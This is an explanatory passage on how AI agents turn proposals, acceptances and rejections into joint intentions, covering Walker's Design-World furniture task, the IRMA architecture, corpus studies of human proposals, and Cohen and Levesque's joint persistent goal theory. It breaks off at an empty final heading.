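# Explicit and implicit communication between AI agents: how proposals, acceptances and rejections produce joint intentions

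## Two agents, one task and different knowledge

Two agents working on the same task rarely know the same things about it. To act together, they have to agree on a plan, which they do mostly by exchanging messages. One agent proposes an action, and the other accepts it, rejects it or suggests something else. Explicit communication is what the messages state. Implicit communication is what the receiver has to infer from what a message leaves unsaid, from the absence of an objection, or from what the other agent does. Researchers study how one agent's proposal becomes a joint intention, meaning an action that both agents are committed to, each counting on the other's commitment. They also study how much the agents should say, since messages take effort to send and read, but leaving something out can cause more trouble than saying it.

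The philosophy behind this subject goes back to J. L. Austin, whose *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) drew attention to utterances that perform acts, such as promising or appointing, instead of describing something. In 1980 the computer scientists Allen and Perrault turned the act of informing into an operator for a planning program, with a precondition (the speaker knows the fact) and an effect (the hearer then knows it too). This operator does not allow the hearer to disagree. In the 1990s Marilyn Walker, then at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, dropped the assumption that a cooperative hearer always accepts, and built Design-World, a simulated world in which two programs negotiate a plan and either may refuse. The problem has since become a practical one for teams of language-model agents. According to *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), current agents do not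 reliably combine their separate observations into well-coordinated decisions.

### Private information and speech acts

In this literature, an agent is a program that takes in observations, keeps a memory and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a single step of a language-model agent. The agent observes, retrieves relevant context from memory, reasons over both, plans, acts through a tool and writes the outcome back to memory. For example, an agent repairing a program would read the error report, recall which fixes have already failed, edit a file and run the tests. Developers put agents into teams when a job needs more skills than one agent can combine without its instructions and goals interfering with each other.

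Information is private when one agent knows or observes it, its partner does not, and their joint choice depends on it. A marble in my pocket that you don't know about is not private information in this sense while we decide where to have lunch, because it doesn't affect that choice. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents in the building game Minecraft who must fill an order for a crafting table. Agent A sees the order, but only agent B sees which of them has to craft the table. A should hand over planks if the job is B's and a finished table if the job is its own. Without a message from B, A cannot tell these situations apart, and when both are equally likely, no rule A could follow will succeed more than half the time.

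What the agents send also matters. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, imagine one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which connector arrived. If the agents name the connectors, they can tell whether the customer received the right one. If there are two equally likely types and the agents exchange only their estimates of the probability of a match, each reports 50% whatever it has seen, so neither learns anything from the other.

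A speech act is a message considered as an action. The same words can perform different speech acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future," which may be a prediction, a command or a threat. The content stays the same, but the force, which is what the speaker is doing with it, varies. Some speech acts also need a response from the other party to succeed. I cannot bet you $100 on an election unless you take the bet. A proposal for joint action resembles a bet in that its outcome depends on the partner's answer. Walker's agents use seven types of message, including proposals, acceptances and rejections.

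### What the agents treat as shared

Each exchange adds to the common ground, the beliefs and intentions that the agents treat as shared. Two agents can hold the same belief without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had written to them jointly, her visit would have been common ground, and either man could have said "shall we pick her up?" without explanation.

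Mutual belief is the usual way to make this exact. Two agents mutually believe something when both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on. Theorists disagree about how many of these levels are needed. The philosophers Bach and Harnish stop at the third, whereas the strongest definition requires infinitely many, which no finite mind could check one by one. Even four levels require 30 separate beliefs for two people (2 + 4 + 8 + 16) and more than 11,000 for a group of ten, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

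In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to avoid the regress. Suppose Ken and Maggy agree aloud to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each knows that this conversation took place, and can tell from it that the other knows this too and that they both expect to meet. One event that both witnessed can therefore replace an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs. A message that has verifiably arrived can do the same for two programs. Walker based her agents' mutual beliefs on Lewis's account and tagged each belief with the strength of the evidence for it, so an agent can distinguish an acceptance that its partner stated from one that it only inferred.

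### Options, intentions and the IRMA loop

Someone who wants to read a certain book today might borrow it from the library or buy it at the bookstore. Both are options while she is deciding. Once she settles on the bookstore, she has an intention. She then works out how to get there and how to pay, and stops considering plans that would keep her from going. The example comes from *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988), which bases a design for artificial agents on this difference between options and intentions. The design is now called IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture), although Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, could not find that name in the 1988 article.

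The problem that Bratman and his co-authors set out to solve is that deliberation takes time. An agent that reconsidered every possible action at every moment would still be thinking when the facts it started from had changed. IRMA therefore uses the agent's existing plans to narrow down what it has to think about, in a repeating loop:

1. Generate options. A means-end reasoner looks at the plans the agent has already adopted and suggests ways of filling in the missing steps. An opportunity analyser adds options that changes in the surroundings have opened up.
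2. Filter them. A compatibility filter drops options that conflict with existing plans. The test has to be cheap, and may be crude: it could, for instance, rule out anything that clashes in time and place with an action the agent already intends.
3. Deliberate. The agent weighs the surviving options against each other, in the light of its beliefs and desires.
4. Commit. The winner becomes an intention, joins the agent's plans, and so shapes the next round of steps 1 and 2.

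A strict filter would make the agent too stubborn, so the design includes an override that lets certain conflicting options through to deliberation. Bratman and his co-authors illustrate it with Rosie, a repair robot that sets out to replace the picture tube of a faulty display but finds that somebody has turned the contrast down. Adjusting the contrast conflicts with the plan to replace the tube, but it is so much cheaper that reconsidering is worthwhile. In another version, the old tube can be repaired, which is slightly better than replacing it, but comparing the two options takes more effort than the better choice saves. No setting of the override prevents all needless reconsideration and all missed opportunities. Cariani explains that the override is useful only if it takes less effort than deliberation, and that if such a quick test could always predict what deliberation would decide,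 the agent would not need to deliberate.

Walker, in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, gave this loop to each of two agents, with a simpler filter because she was not studying when an agent should override its plans. Her larger change was to how agents commit to an option. In Tileworld, an earlier simulation with the same architecture, a lone agent moves around a grid filling holes, and its own decision is enough to turn an option into an intention. In Walker's Design-World, each agent considers its partner's proposals alongside its own options, and an option becomes an intention only if both agents accept it. Even if Kim has concluded that her green lamp belongs in the study, putting it there is still an option for the team, meaning a possible action that not all of the agents have committed to.

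### Furnishing a two-room house

Walker's two simulated agents, Kim and Bill, must agree on how to furnish a house with a study and a living room. A full plan puts four items in each room. Each agent starts with 12 items of furniture, and every item has a colour and a value between 10 and 56 points. In the standard version of the task, a plan scores the sum of the values of its validly placed items, so a half-furnished house still earns points. One finished plan that Walker prints scores 434 points, close to the 448 that eight items at the maximum value would score.

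In Walker's (1994) *Experimentally Evaluating Communicative Strategies*, the agents start with mutual beliefs about which items exist and how many points each is worth. Each agent's knowledge of which items it holds, and their colours, is private. Both agents want the best result for the team, so they have no need to bargain in the ordinary sense and no reason to mislead each other about what a couch is worth. Bill still cannot work out the best plan alone, because he does not know what Kim can contribute.

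The two agents also differ in what they can recall. Walker adapted a model by the psychologist Landauer in which memory is a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 locations. A pointer moves through the grid in short random steps, and the agent stores each new fact at the pointer's current location. To recall something, the agent searches outward from the pointer, up to a fixed radius. Facts within that radius are salient, meaning that they are in working memory and the agent can use them in reasoning. With a radius of 1, the agent reaches seven locations and remembers only the last few things it took in, while a radius of 16 lets it reach everything it knows. Recent facts tend to lie near the pointer, and repeated facts lie in several places, so both are easier to find. Facts are never deleted, but they can fall outside the search radius as the pointer moves.

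Kim can therefore know that the green rug is worth 56 points but be unable to use that fact when Bill proposes the rug. The value is her warrant, the reason for adopting the option, and without it she cannot properly compare the rug with anything else. If she can't think of an alternative, she accepts, assuming that any item is better than none. People seem to allow for the same weakness in one another. In *The Role of Cognitive Modeling in Achieving Communicative Intentions*, Walker and Rambow report a conversation about where to go for Indian food in which somebody said "Listen to Ramesh. He's Indian." Everyone present already knew that Ramesh was Indian, and Walker and Rambow explain that the speaker wanted the listeners to have this fact in mind when they decided.

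In one simulated dialogue, Bill proposes putting his green rug in the study. Kim replies by proposing her green lamp for the same room, and Bill then proposes his green couch. Kim objects and proposes her purple couch instead. Bill answers that the green couch is worth 56 points and would be better to use. The rug and the lamp are now part of the plan, although neither agent has said "I accept".

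### Three things called "implicit"

The word "implicit" covers several things in this field, and an agent's designer can choose each of them independently of the others.

An agent can leave content out of a message when its partner can supply it. Suppose the agents have agreed to put a green chair in the study, and two items of the same colour in one room make a matched pair. Bill can simply propose putting the green couch there, trusting Kim to remember the chair and notice the pair. He can also remind her of the chair, or state the whole argument. The short version follows a traditional rule of efficient conversation, which is not to tell people what they already know or could infer. Walker objects that the rule assumes hearers keep everything they know in mind and draw every inference, and that it considers only the effort of speaking. Human speakers don't follow it consistently. In 55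 dialogues from a radio programme giving financial advice, she found that about 12% of utterances were redundant, because their content had already been stated or could be inferred. If an agent leaves content out, its partner may fail to supply it and judge the proposal without the reason meant to support it.

An agent can also accept a proposal implicitly. When Kim moves on to the lamp without commenting on the rug, Bill concludes that she has accepted his proposal. He can infer this from a convention that Walker calls the collaborative principle, which requires participants to give evidence of a discrepancy in belief as soon as they detect one. But an agent that has misread a proposal, or forgotten a better option, detects no discrepancy and carries on just as an agreeing partner would. The other agent is then relying on a commitment that its partner never made. This risk is separate from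 that of leaving content out of a proposal, which can lead to a bad decision about the furniture. Bill could give every reason for the rug and still have only Kim's silence to go on, or he could give no reasons and get an explicit acceptance.

Actions can also convey information that no message does. Someone who looks at her watch may be telling her companion that they should leave, in which case the glance is a speech act performed without words. If she only wants to know the time, the glance is addressed to nobody, although her companion may still learn something from it. Design-World has no counterpart to this, because its agents settle the plan through messages alone. If they could move furniture as they talked, Kim might carry her lamp into the study. Bill would then know where the lamp is, but he would have to guess whether she considers the matter settled, is trying the lamp out, or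 is clearing space in the other room. If he disagreed, someone would have to carry the lamp back.

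## The speech acts and what each one does

The agents in Design-World negotiate with seven types of message: open, close, propose, accept, reject, ask and say. Each message has a sender, a receiver and one piece of content, which may be an option, an intention or a belief. Walker defines each type by what the receiver does with it. Reject appears twice in the table below because it can carry either an option or a belief.

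| Message | Content | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| Open | an option | Marks that part of the conversation as open |
| Propose | an option | Evaluates the option, then accepts or rejects it |
| Ask | a belief with a blank in it | Looks in memory for beliefs that fit, and sends each one back in a say message |
| Say | a belief | Stores the belief |
| Accept | an option | Stores the option as an intention of both agents, along with the effects of the action |
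| Reject | a rival option | Compares the rival with its own proposal, then accepts the rival or rejects it with a reason |
| Reject | a belief | Stores the belief |
| Close | an intention | Closes that part of the conversation |

An agent in Design-World can store a claim in memory without believing it, and its memory can contain contradictory claims. When Kim needs to know whether something is true, she collects the related claims she can retrieve and works out from them what to believe. So Bill can tell Kim something without her coming to believe it, which the inform operator of 1980 did not allow for.

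### Answering a proposal

A proposal takes the most work to process. Suppose Bill proposes putting his green rug in the study. Kim goes through five steps:

1. She checks the option against her beliefs. If she believes something that contradicts one of its preconditions, the option fails here.
2. She infers the preconditions and stores them. Bill can only put a green rug in the study if he has one, so she learns something about his private inventory that he never stated.
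3. She generates rival options, meaning other ways of achieving what the rug is for. Here that means other items that could fill a place in the study.
4. She compares the value of the rug with the values of the rivals.
5. She accepts or rejects the proposal.

In some other models of the time, an agent that had agreed to work on a joint plan had to accept each step its partner proposed. In Walker's model, an agent can reject any particular rug its partner proposes, even when both agents want a furnished house equally.

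Kim can reject the rug by naming something better, which makes her rejection a counter-proposal. She can also give a reason, such as a precondition that doesn't hold. If Bill had proposed using her red lamp, for example, she could reply that she doesn't have one. Bill only has to store a reason, but he has to compare a counter-proposal with his own option and accept it if it is better. If it isn't, he has to explain why when he rejects it. Without this explanation, two agents that remembered different facts could keep proposing the same two items to each other indefinitely.

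Walker's agents combine these messages into larger moves: openings, proposals, clarifications, acceptances, rejections and closings. A move can take several forms. Bill can make a proposal with a single propose message, or add a say message that gives Kim a reason to agree. Kim can ask for clarification before she answers, and her acceptance can be implicit. One turn may contain several moves, and either agent can start the discussion of the next piece of furniture.

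### Bill and Kim, message by message

The conversation about the study shows how the status of each option changes. Bill and Kim exchange six messages, none of which is an accept.

| Message | Open | Accepted | Rejected | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bill proposes his green rug | green rug | none | none | Kim has not responded yet |
| 2. Kim proposes her green lamp | green lamp | green rug | none | Kim moved on without objecting to the rug |
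| 3. Bill proposes his green couch | green couch | green rug, green lamp | none | Bill moved on without objecting to the lamp |
| 4. Kim rejects, naming her purple couch | purple couch | green rug, green lamp | green couch | A counter-proposal rejects the option it would replace |
| 5. Bill says the green couch is worth 56 points | purple couch | green rug, green lamp | green couch | A say message adds a belief but does not change the status of any option |
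| 6. Bill rejects, naming the green couch again | green couch | green rug, green lamp | purple couch | Bill has turned down Kim's couch and put his own forward again |

Kim's rejection in message 4 is a mistake, because no item can be worth more than 56 points. The value of the green couch was probably not salient when she compared the two options. Bill follows the rule that rejecting a counter-proposal requires a reason, and he gives the couch's value as his. He sends it before his rejection, so Kim has it in working memory when she reconsiders.

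Walker's excerpt ends there, with the green couch an open proposal again. The last line appears to contain a mistake, because the message has the number of Kim's purple-couch option but describes Bill's green couch. Walker defines the option in a rejection as the counter-proposal, so the description must be the correct part.

### Several proposals at once

Only one proposal can be open at a time in this scheme, so when Kim brings up the lamp, the rug is settled. People do not always work this way. *The agreement process* (Di Eugenio, Jordan and colleagues, 2000) includes a typed conversation between two people who are furnishing a house from a shared budget. After both have listed their sofas, one asks about lamps. The other offers a blue floor lamp but wants to choose the sofa first, to know how much money is left. The first then suggests a blue sofa together with the blue lamp, since the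 two match and use up the budget, and the other agrees to both. If asking about lamps had settled the sofa, they could not have considered the two together.

Walker acknowledges that her scheme would need an extension to handle this, and cites Candace Sidner's work as an example. Sidner's *An Artificial Discourse Language for Collaborative Negotiation* (1994) presents a language in which agents propose beliefs that they want to hold mutually. The partner can reject the belief, propose another or ask for support. The messages show what each agent believes, so an observer can follow how the two come to agree or fail to. Sidner also keeps a record of which proposals are accepted, open and rejected. With such a record, Kim could turn to the lamp while the proposal about the rug was still open. But then Bill could no longer treat her change of subject as agreement, and one of them would have to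 come back to the rug.

The record also helps an agent recognise what kind of message it has received. Sidner explains in *On Discourse relations, rhetorical relations and rhetoric* that to recognise a counter-proposal, the hearer has to consider the beliefs and intentions the utterance conveys, together with what the two agents already mutually believe, what they have yet to agree on and what one of them holds to be false. The utterance's relation to earlier utterances is not what makes it a counter-proposal. "Let's put the purple couch in the study" is an ordinary proposal if nobody has mentioned a couch, but a counter-proposal if a proposal to put a green couch there is still open. To tell which it is, the hearer still has to work out what the speaker is planning.

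Sidner's working hypothesis is that human conversation follows such cycles of negotiation. Di Eugenio and her co-authors object that she gives no empirical support for her claim that proposals followed by acceptances or rejections are the typical pattern. Sidner's artificial conversations are also more repetitive than human ones, because each message can serve only one function. A person who replies "yours sounds good" can evaluate a sofa and accept it in the same remark.

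*COLLAGEN* (Rich and Sidner, 1998) later used a version of the language in a working assistant that helps a user plan air travel, such as a sales trip with several stops. The user chooses from a menu of English phrases, and the program turns each choice into a message in the artificial language, so it never has to infer whether a remark was a proposal. The menu also lets the user stop, retry or undo proposing a route. Walker's seven message types include none for withdrawing a proposal, so Bill cannot withdraw his proposal of the green rug if he thinks of something better before Kim answers.

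### Disagreeing about the reasons

Walker's agents exchange single reasons, such as that the couch is worth 56 points or that the lamp doesn't exist. People who consult an adviser often disagree about a reason, and then about the reason for that reason. *Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation*, by Chu-Carroll and Carberry, describes a cycle of proposing, evaluating and modifying for such cases. One agent proposes actions and beliefs for the shared plan. The other evaluates them against its own beliefs and, if it cannot accept them, proposes modifications. The first agent then evaluates the modifications and may propose changes to them. The cycle can repeat inside itself because Chu-Carroll and Carberry found disagreements that continued past the first conflict and its immediate resolution. Researchers who studied conversations in libraries had found none that did, but Chu-Carroll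 and Carberry looked at consultations on other subjects.

Their example concerns a university adviser, played by the system, and a student. The system believes that Dr. Smith is teaching AI next semester. The student replies that he isn't, because he is going on sabbatical next year. The system starts with the student's evidence and works up to the conclusion:

- It has two pieces of evidence against the sabbatical. It believes that Dr. Smith has postponed his sabbatical until 1997, and that he will not be visiting IBM next year, which may be the only place he wants to spend one. The system therefore rejects the claim that he will be away.
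- It agrees that a professor on sabbatical does not teach.
- It still rejects the student's conclusion, because the only argument for it depends on a sabbatical that the system does not believe in.

The system rates each belief as warranted, strong or weak. A piece of evidence is only as strong as the weaker of the belief itself and its connection to the conclusion. If the evidence on one side clearly outweighs the evidence on the other, the system decides. If the two sides are close, it asks for more information first. It also ignores disagreements that make no difference to whether it accepts the conclusion. If it had accepted the student's conclusion on other grounds, it would not have argued about the sabbatical.

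When the system does have to argue, it first predicts whether refuting the student's evidence would be enough to change the student's mind. If not, it considers attacking the conclusion directly, and then attacking both. It can modify the proposal only after both agents have come to regard the disputed belief as unacceptable. Walker's agents have no comparable process, since an agent that receives a reason for a rejection only stores it. Design-World hardly needs more, because its agents agree from the start on what each item is worth, but an agent whose partner holds different evidence needs a way to decide which reason to challenge. The cycle depends on Chu-Carroll and Carberry's assumption that neither agent will mislead the other or withhold information for later advantage.

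### What people treat as a proposal

Design-World agents label their messages, so Kim always knows when Bill has proposed something, but people usually don't label theirs. *An Empirical Investigation of Proposals in Collaborative Dialogues* (Di Eugenio, Moore and colleagues, 1998) studies how people recognise proposals, using a version of Walker's furniture task adapted for pairs of people. Each participant had a private budget and a private list of furniture with colours and prices. The pairs pooled their money and had to agree on every purchase. Their most important purchases were a living-room sofa and a dining table with four chairs, and they earned further points for matching colours, buying more furniture and spending all their money. They typed to each other from separate rooms and could not interrupt. The corpus contains 24 of these conversations.

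Two coders each labelled the same 482 utterances, 44% of the corpus. They adapted a draft scheme from the Discourse Resource Initiative, a project for sharing labelled conversations. Among other things, the coders recorded:

- whether the utterance made a claim about the world;
- how it bore on what the hearer would do next, by directing the hearer to act, laying out an option or requesting information;
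- whether it committed the speaker to an action, and if so, whether that commitment depended on the hearer's agreement (an "offer") or not (a "commit");
- whether it answered a question;
- whether it accepted or rejected an earlier proposal, or held the decision open for further discussion.

Di Eugenio and colleagues measured the coders' agreement with kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.83 for claims, 0.79 for answers, 0.72 for effects on the hearer and for the speaker's commitments, and only 0.54 for acceptance, rejection and holding. On the researchers' scale, anything below 0.67 is too unreliable to draw conclusions from. They point out that the labels for acceptance, rejection and holding were rare, which can lower kappa, and that they had put less work into defining them. Still, two experts reading a transcript could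 not reliably tell when one person had accepted another's proposal. This casts doubt on studies of acceptance that relied on a single coder, and the researchers name one of Walker's as an example. It does not affect her Design-World results, because the simulated agents record their own acceptances.

The researchers therefore looked for proposals using the labels that had proved more reliable. They suggested that an utterance is a well-formed proposal if it directs the hearer towards an action, offers the speaker's commitment, and comes when the pair have exchanged enough information to have at least one workable choice. A situation that meets this last condition is "determinate". If one person has named a sofa but doesn't yet know what sofas the other has, the situation is indeterminate.

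If the definition is right, people should commit themselves in response to such utterances. Of the 58 antecedents of commitments that the researchers identified, 25 (43%) fitted the definition. These well-formed proposals were the largest group, but people also committed themselves in response to things that did not fit. In another 12 cases, the speaker was responding to a commitment that somebody had already expressed, apparently just to confirm it.

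The researchers then checked whether anyone had ignored a well-formed proposal. Fifteen proposals received no direct commitment, but the participants had committed to nine of them indirectly and answered four with counter-proposals. The 1998 paper attributes the two that received no response to a pair who were not collaborating much. According to the 2000 paper, only one of the two came from that pair's conversation, and the coders should have linked the other to a later alternative. The result supports the definition, although the researchers identified the indirect commitments after seeing which proposals seemed to lack an answer.

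They also predicted that when someone commits to an offer made too early, the conversation between the offer and the commitment will have supplied the missing information. This held in six of seven cases.

### Three hard cases

In one of those early offers, a participant types "i have a blue sofa for 300" and adds that it is her cheapest. Her partner replies that he has a yellow one for 350, his cheapest, and then types "yours sounds good." Nobody had mentioned a sofa before her, so she could not yet know whether hers was the better buy. If he had described the yellow sofa first, the same words from her would have been a proposal. Di Eugenio and colleagues later called such a suggestion a "partner decidable option", meaning that the speaker cannot decide yet but believes that the partner can.

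Walker's scheme does not distinguish these two situations. Each of her agents proposes the best option it can find, without first asking what its partner has. The 2000 paper considers a similar account, in which an agent always commits itself to something before speaking, and gives two arguments against it. First, people sometimes list several competing options in one utterance, and they can hardly be committed to all of them. Second, a commitment made in ignorance of the partner's options has to be easy to give up, but in the IRMA design commitments are meant to save the agent from reconsidering. The paper concedes that researchers have never agreed on how firm a commitment should be. In Design-World, proposing too early does little harm, because Kim can name a better item if she remembers one. None of her items could beat Bill's green rug, which was worth 56 points.

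Every proposal in Design-World is conditional on agreement, because Bill will put the rug in the study only if Kim accepts. People also make one action conditional on another. In one conversation from the corpus, a participant wants to replace an "ugly red dining room" that she and her partner have already agreed on. She will buy a green table if he buys green chairs. He has only two green chairs, asks whether she has two more, and says he would rather keep what they have. He changes his mind when she explains that the savings would pay for a matching yellow sofa and rug. Each Design-World proposal in the printed dialogue places a single item, so Bill would have to split such an offer into separate proposals for the table and the chairs. Kim could then accept the table and refuse the chairs, even though Bill wanted the table only if the chairs came with it.

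People sometimes accept only part of a proposal. One participant offered a blue lamp, a green table and four chairs in a single turn, and the partner replied that the lamp and table sounded good "but the chairs seem expensive." The coding scheme has labels for accepting or rejecting part of a proposal, but the coders had trouble when somebody replied to a long list with a new offer that included some of the same items. Such a reply commits the speaker to the repeated items and only offers the new ones. The coders had to label it as either a commitment or an offer, and they chose "offer".

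An agent using Walker's messages could give the same answer with two accepts and a reject if the lamp, the table and the chairs were all open as separate proposals. Her scheme would first need the extension for several open proposals, and the agents would have to keep track of why they wanted each item. If they wanted the table only because it matched the chairs, rejecting the chairs would remove the reason for buying the table, even though the partner had just accepted it.

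## Why an option becomes a joint intention only when both accept it

In Design-World, an option becomes a team intention only if both agents accept it, explicitly or implicitly. When Bill proposes the green rug, he also accepts it, because he has already compared it with the other items he remembers. Once Kim accepts it too, it becomes an intention of both agents, and each records which of them will carry it out. Walker applies the rule to each step of the plan separately.

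### The argument for the rule

Each agent controls only its own actions. Bill can put his rug in the study, but he can't put Kim's lamp there or stop her from filling the last place in the room with something else, so his plan works only if Kim acts on it too. He has little basis for predicting her actions instead of agreeing on them with her, because he doesn't know which lamps she has. Drivers do coordinate by predicting that others will follow the rules of the road, but Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) point out in *On Acting Together* that nobody would call ordinary traffic teamwork.

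Each agent may also know a reason against the option. Kim may have a better rug, or know that she doesn't own the red lamp Bill is counting on, so the team has a reason to consult her before settling on anything, while the plan is still easy to change. This doesn't by itself show that she needs a veto, since Bill could ask her for everything she knows and then decide alone.

Consultation doesn't give the agents anything to rely on. Once they have settled on the rug, Kim stops considering other uses for that place in the study. She wastes her effort if Bill is still thinking about a different rug, and he wastes his if she never meant to leave room for the one they chose. Each therefore needs the other to be committed, and needs evidence of it. Kim gets that evidence from Bill's proposal, and Bill gets it from her acceptance.

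These premises show that both agents must be committed to the action, and that each must be able to tell that the other is. They don't show that this requires a proposal and an answer. Agents that can watch each other may not need them, but Kim and Bill do, because they learn about each other's furniture only through messages.

### Why two separate intentions are not enough

A formal version of the rule must define the agents' commitment. The simplest definition is that each agent intends to do its part and both know this. Levesque and colleagues test this definition on a two-car convoy, in which driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows the way home. Each driver intends to do his part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe this.

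If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal as impossible, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off and leaving B behind. Or B may recognise a street, consider the goal achieved and pull over. Even if neither happens, the arrangement can fail because each driver knows that either could. If B stops because of engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop.

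In the theory of Levesque and colleagues, a single agent has a persistent goal if it believes the goal is not yet achieved, wants it achieved, and keeps wanting this until it believes that the goal has been reached, can never be reached or no longer has a point. This definition can't be extended to two agents just by replacing "believes" with "mutually believe". The extended definition would require both agents to keep the goal until they mutually believe that it is impossible, but an agent that discovers this alone drops the goal immediately. The definition would then imply that the two never had a joint goal, merely because one of them found out first.

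### The joint persistent goal

The solution is to let a partner drop the goal for good reason but require it to tell the other. Cohen and Levesque (1991) developed this theory further in *Teamwork*. The definitions below use the slightly fuller version from Smith and Cohen's *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*. The agents are x and y, p is the goal, and q is the reason for pursuing it. BEL and GOAL stand for what an agent believes and wants, and MB for mutual belief. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ◇p means that p will be true at some point, and □¬p means that p will never be true.

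An agent x has a weak achievement goal towards its partner y in any of four cases:

```
WAG(x, y, p, q) =
    [¬BEL(x, p)   ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p)]
  ∨ [BEL(x, p)    ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p))]
  ∨ [BEL(x, □¬p)  ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p))]
  ∨ [BEL(x, ¬q)   ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, ¬q))]
```

The two agents have a joint persistent goal when three conditions hold together:

```
JPG(x, y, p, q) =
    MB(x, y, ¬p)
  ∧ MB(x, y, GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ GOAL(y, ◇p))
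  ∧ until [MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q)],
      MB(x, y, WAG(x, y, p, q) ∧ WAG(y, x, p, q))
```

In words, the agents mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both want it to become true. They also continue to mutually believe that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that p has come true, will never come true, or is no longer relevant.

Suppose p is having the green rug in the study, and q is that Kim and Bill are still furnishing the study. If Bill finds that moths have eaten the rug, he stops trying to put it there, but he then has the goal of making it mutually believed that the rug is unusable. If he has already laid the rug, or learns that nobody will be using the study, he has to make that mutually believed instead. Kim can therefore keep planning around the rug until she hears from him. In the convoy, B has to signal once he knows his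 way home, and A can assume that B is still following until B signals.

Levesque and colleagues prove that each partner in a joint persistent goal is also individually committed to it. A partner can't drop the goal merely because it suspects that the other has. They give two reasons why this is rational, even though one partner, Kim, could be working on a plan that the other, Bill, already knows is hopeless. First, Kim knows that Bill is committed to telling her, so she will not waste effort indefinitely. Second, joint projects would collapse if partners gave up at the first doubt. They compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each choose what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

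They define a joint intention as agents' joint persistent goal of doing something together while mutually believing throughout that they are doing it. This helps explain why people lifting something together say "ready" at the start and "uh-huh" along the way. An agent with a joint intention to lift a piano is not committed to lifting its end regardless of what happens at the other, and it may refuse to do its part if it discovers that its partner can't lift.

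The theory assumes that once an agent judges a goal impossible, it never changes its mind. It also assumes that the agents can always reach the mutual belief they need, which is doubtful if messages can get lost.

### From a request to a joint goal

The definition describes a commitment that already exists. In 1996, Smith and Cohen worked out how messages could create one. They treat every message as an attempt with a goal and a minimum result. If I ask you to close the door, my goal is that you close it, but the minimum result is that you understand what I want. I may give up if you refuse, but I will ask again if you didn't hear me.

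They also need a stronger version of the weak goal, in which the agent is committed to the goal, or to telling its partner why it dropped it, rather than merely wanting these things. The table shows what each exchange commits the agents to.

| Exchange | The requester's commitment | The hearer's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Request | To getting the action done, and to telling the hearer if that changes | None |
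| Request, then refusal | None arising from the request | None |
| Request, then counter-offer | None arising from the original request | Will do something different if the requester asks for it |
| Request, then confirmation | To the joint goal | To the joint goal |
| Request, confirmation, report that the action is done, agreement that it is | Discharged | Discharged |

The requester is committed before the hearer answers. When Bill asks Kim to put her lamp in the study, he makes it public that he wants this done and that he will tell her if he finds it impossible or pointless. Smith and Cohen describe such a requester as already treating the hearer as a member of the team. Kim has no obligation to him yet and can refuse for any reason, such as a conflicting goal. If she refuses, Bill cannot get what he asked for, so he no longer has to pursue it. He may still want a lamp in the study and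 look for one elsewhere.

Theorem 3 in their paper covers the case in which the hearer agrees. If x and y mutually know that x asked y to do an action a, and that y then confirmed, it follows that they have a joint persistent goal:

```
JPG(x, y, y has done a, x is still committed to y's doing a)
```

The last term is the reason q. The joint goal depends on the requester's own commitment, so if Bill withdraws his request, Kim is no longer committed either.

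Proving the theorem requires establishing the three conditions in the definition. First, the agents must mutually believe that y has not done a yet. Second, they must mutually believe that both want it done, which the request establishes for x and the confirmation for y. Third, each must keep the weak goal until they mutually believe that the matter is closed, a commitment each made by sending its message. Smith and Cohen only sketch this proof.

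The proof needs several assumptions, most of which Smith, Cohen and colleagues, in *Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory*, later listed explicitly:

- The agents are sincere, and each believes that the other is. An agent that wants its partner to believe something wants it to believe something true.
- Both agents mutually know which messages they have exchanged. Smith and colleagues secure this by assuming that the channel is reliable and that both agents believe it is.
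- The agents use the same symbols for the same things, and know what stage their conversation has reached.

A sincere agent can still be wrong. Kim may sincerely agree to contribute a lamp she no longer has, and the joint goal then exists until she discovers her mistake and tells Bill.

The theory has more trouble with an agent that simply changes its mind. Suppose Kim confirms, later loses interest in the lamp and tells Bill that she won't provide it. One would like to say that she has violated a joint commitment. Smith and Cohen admit in a footnote that, under their model, it only follows that there never was one, because the definition requires her to keep the goal. Theorem 3 derives the joint goal from the two messages, so it must also assume that the agents will not drop a goal on a whim.

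The theorem also doesn't fit Bill's rug exactly, because he is offering to do something himself. For such cases, Smith and colleagues define a standing offer, in which the speaker will commit to an action if the hearer tells him that she wants it done. They prove that the two have a joint persistent goal once the speaker has made a standing offer, the hearer has replied that she wants the action, and the speaker has confirmed. Until the hearer replies, the speaker has no duty to tell her that the offer has lapsed. Neither can be sure of the outcome until the exchange is over, whereas a request commits the requester immediately.

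An agent can also help another without waiting for acceptance. In an example from the same paper, a bystander sees a woman carrying packages at a door, says "Let me help you" and opens it. He is committed only while he believes she wants the door open. He doesn't have to tell her if he stops or whether he succeeded, and she doesn't have to tell him if she decides not to go in. Smith and colleagues consider this adequate when the two can see each other or when failure matters little, but too fragile for actions that take a lot of time or resources.

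### Other accounts of acting together

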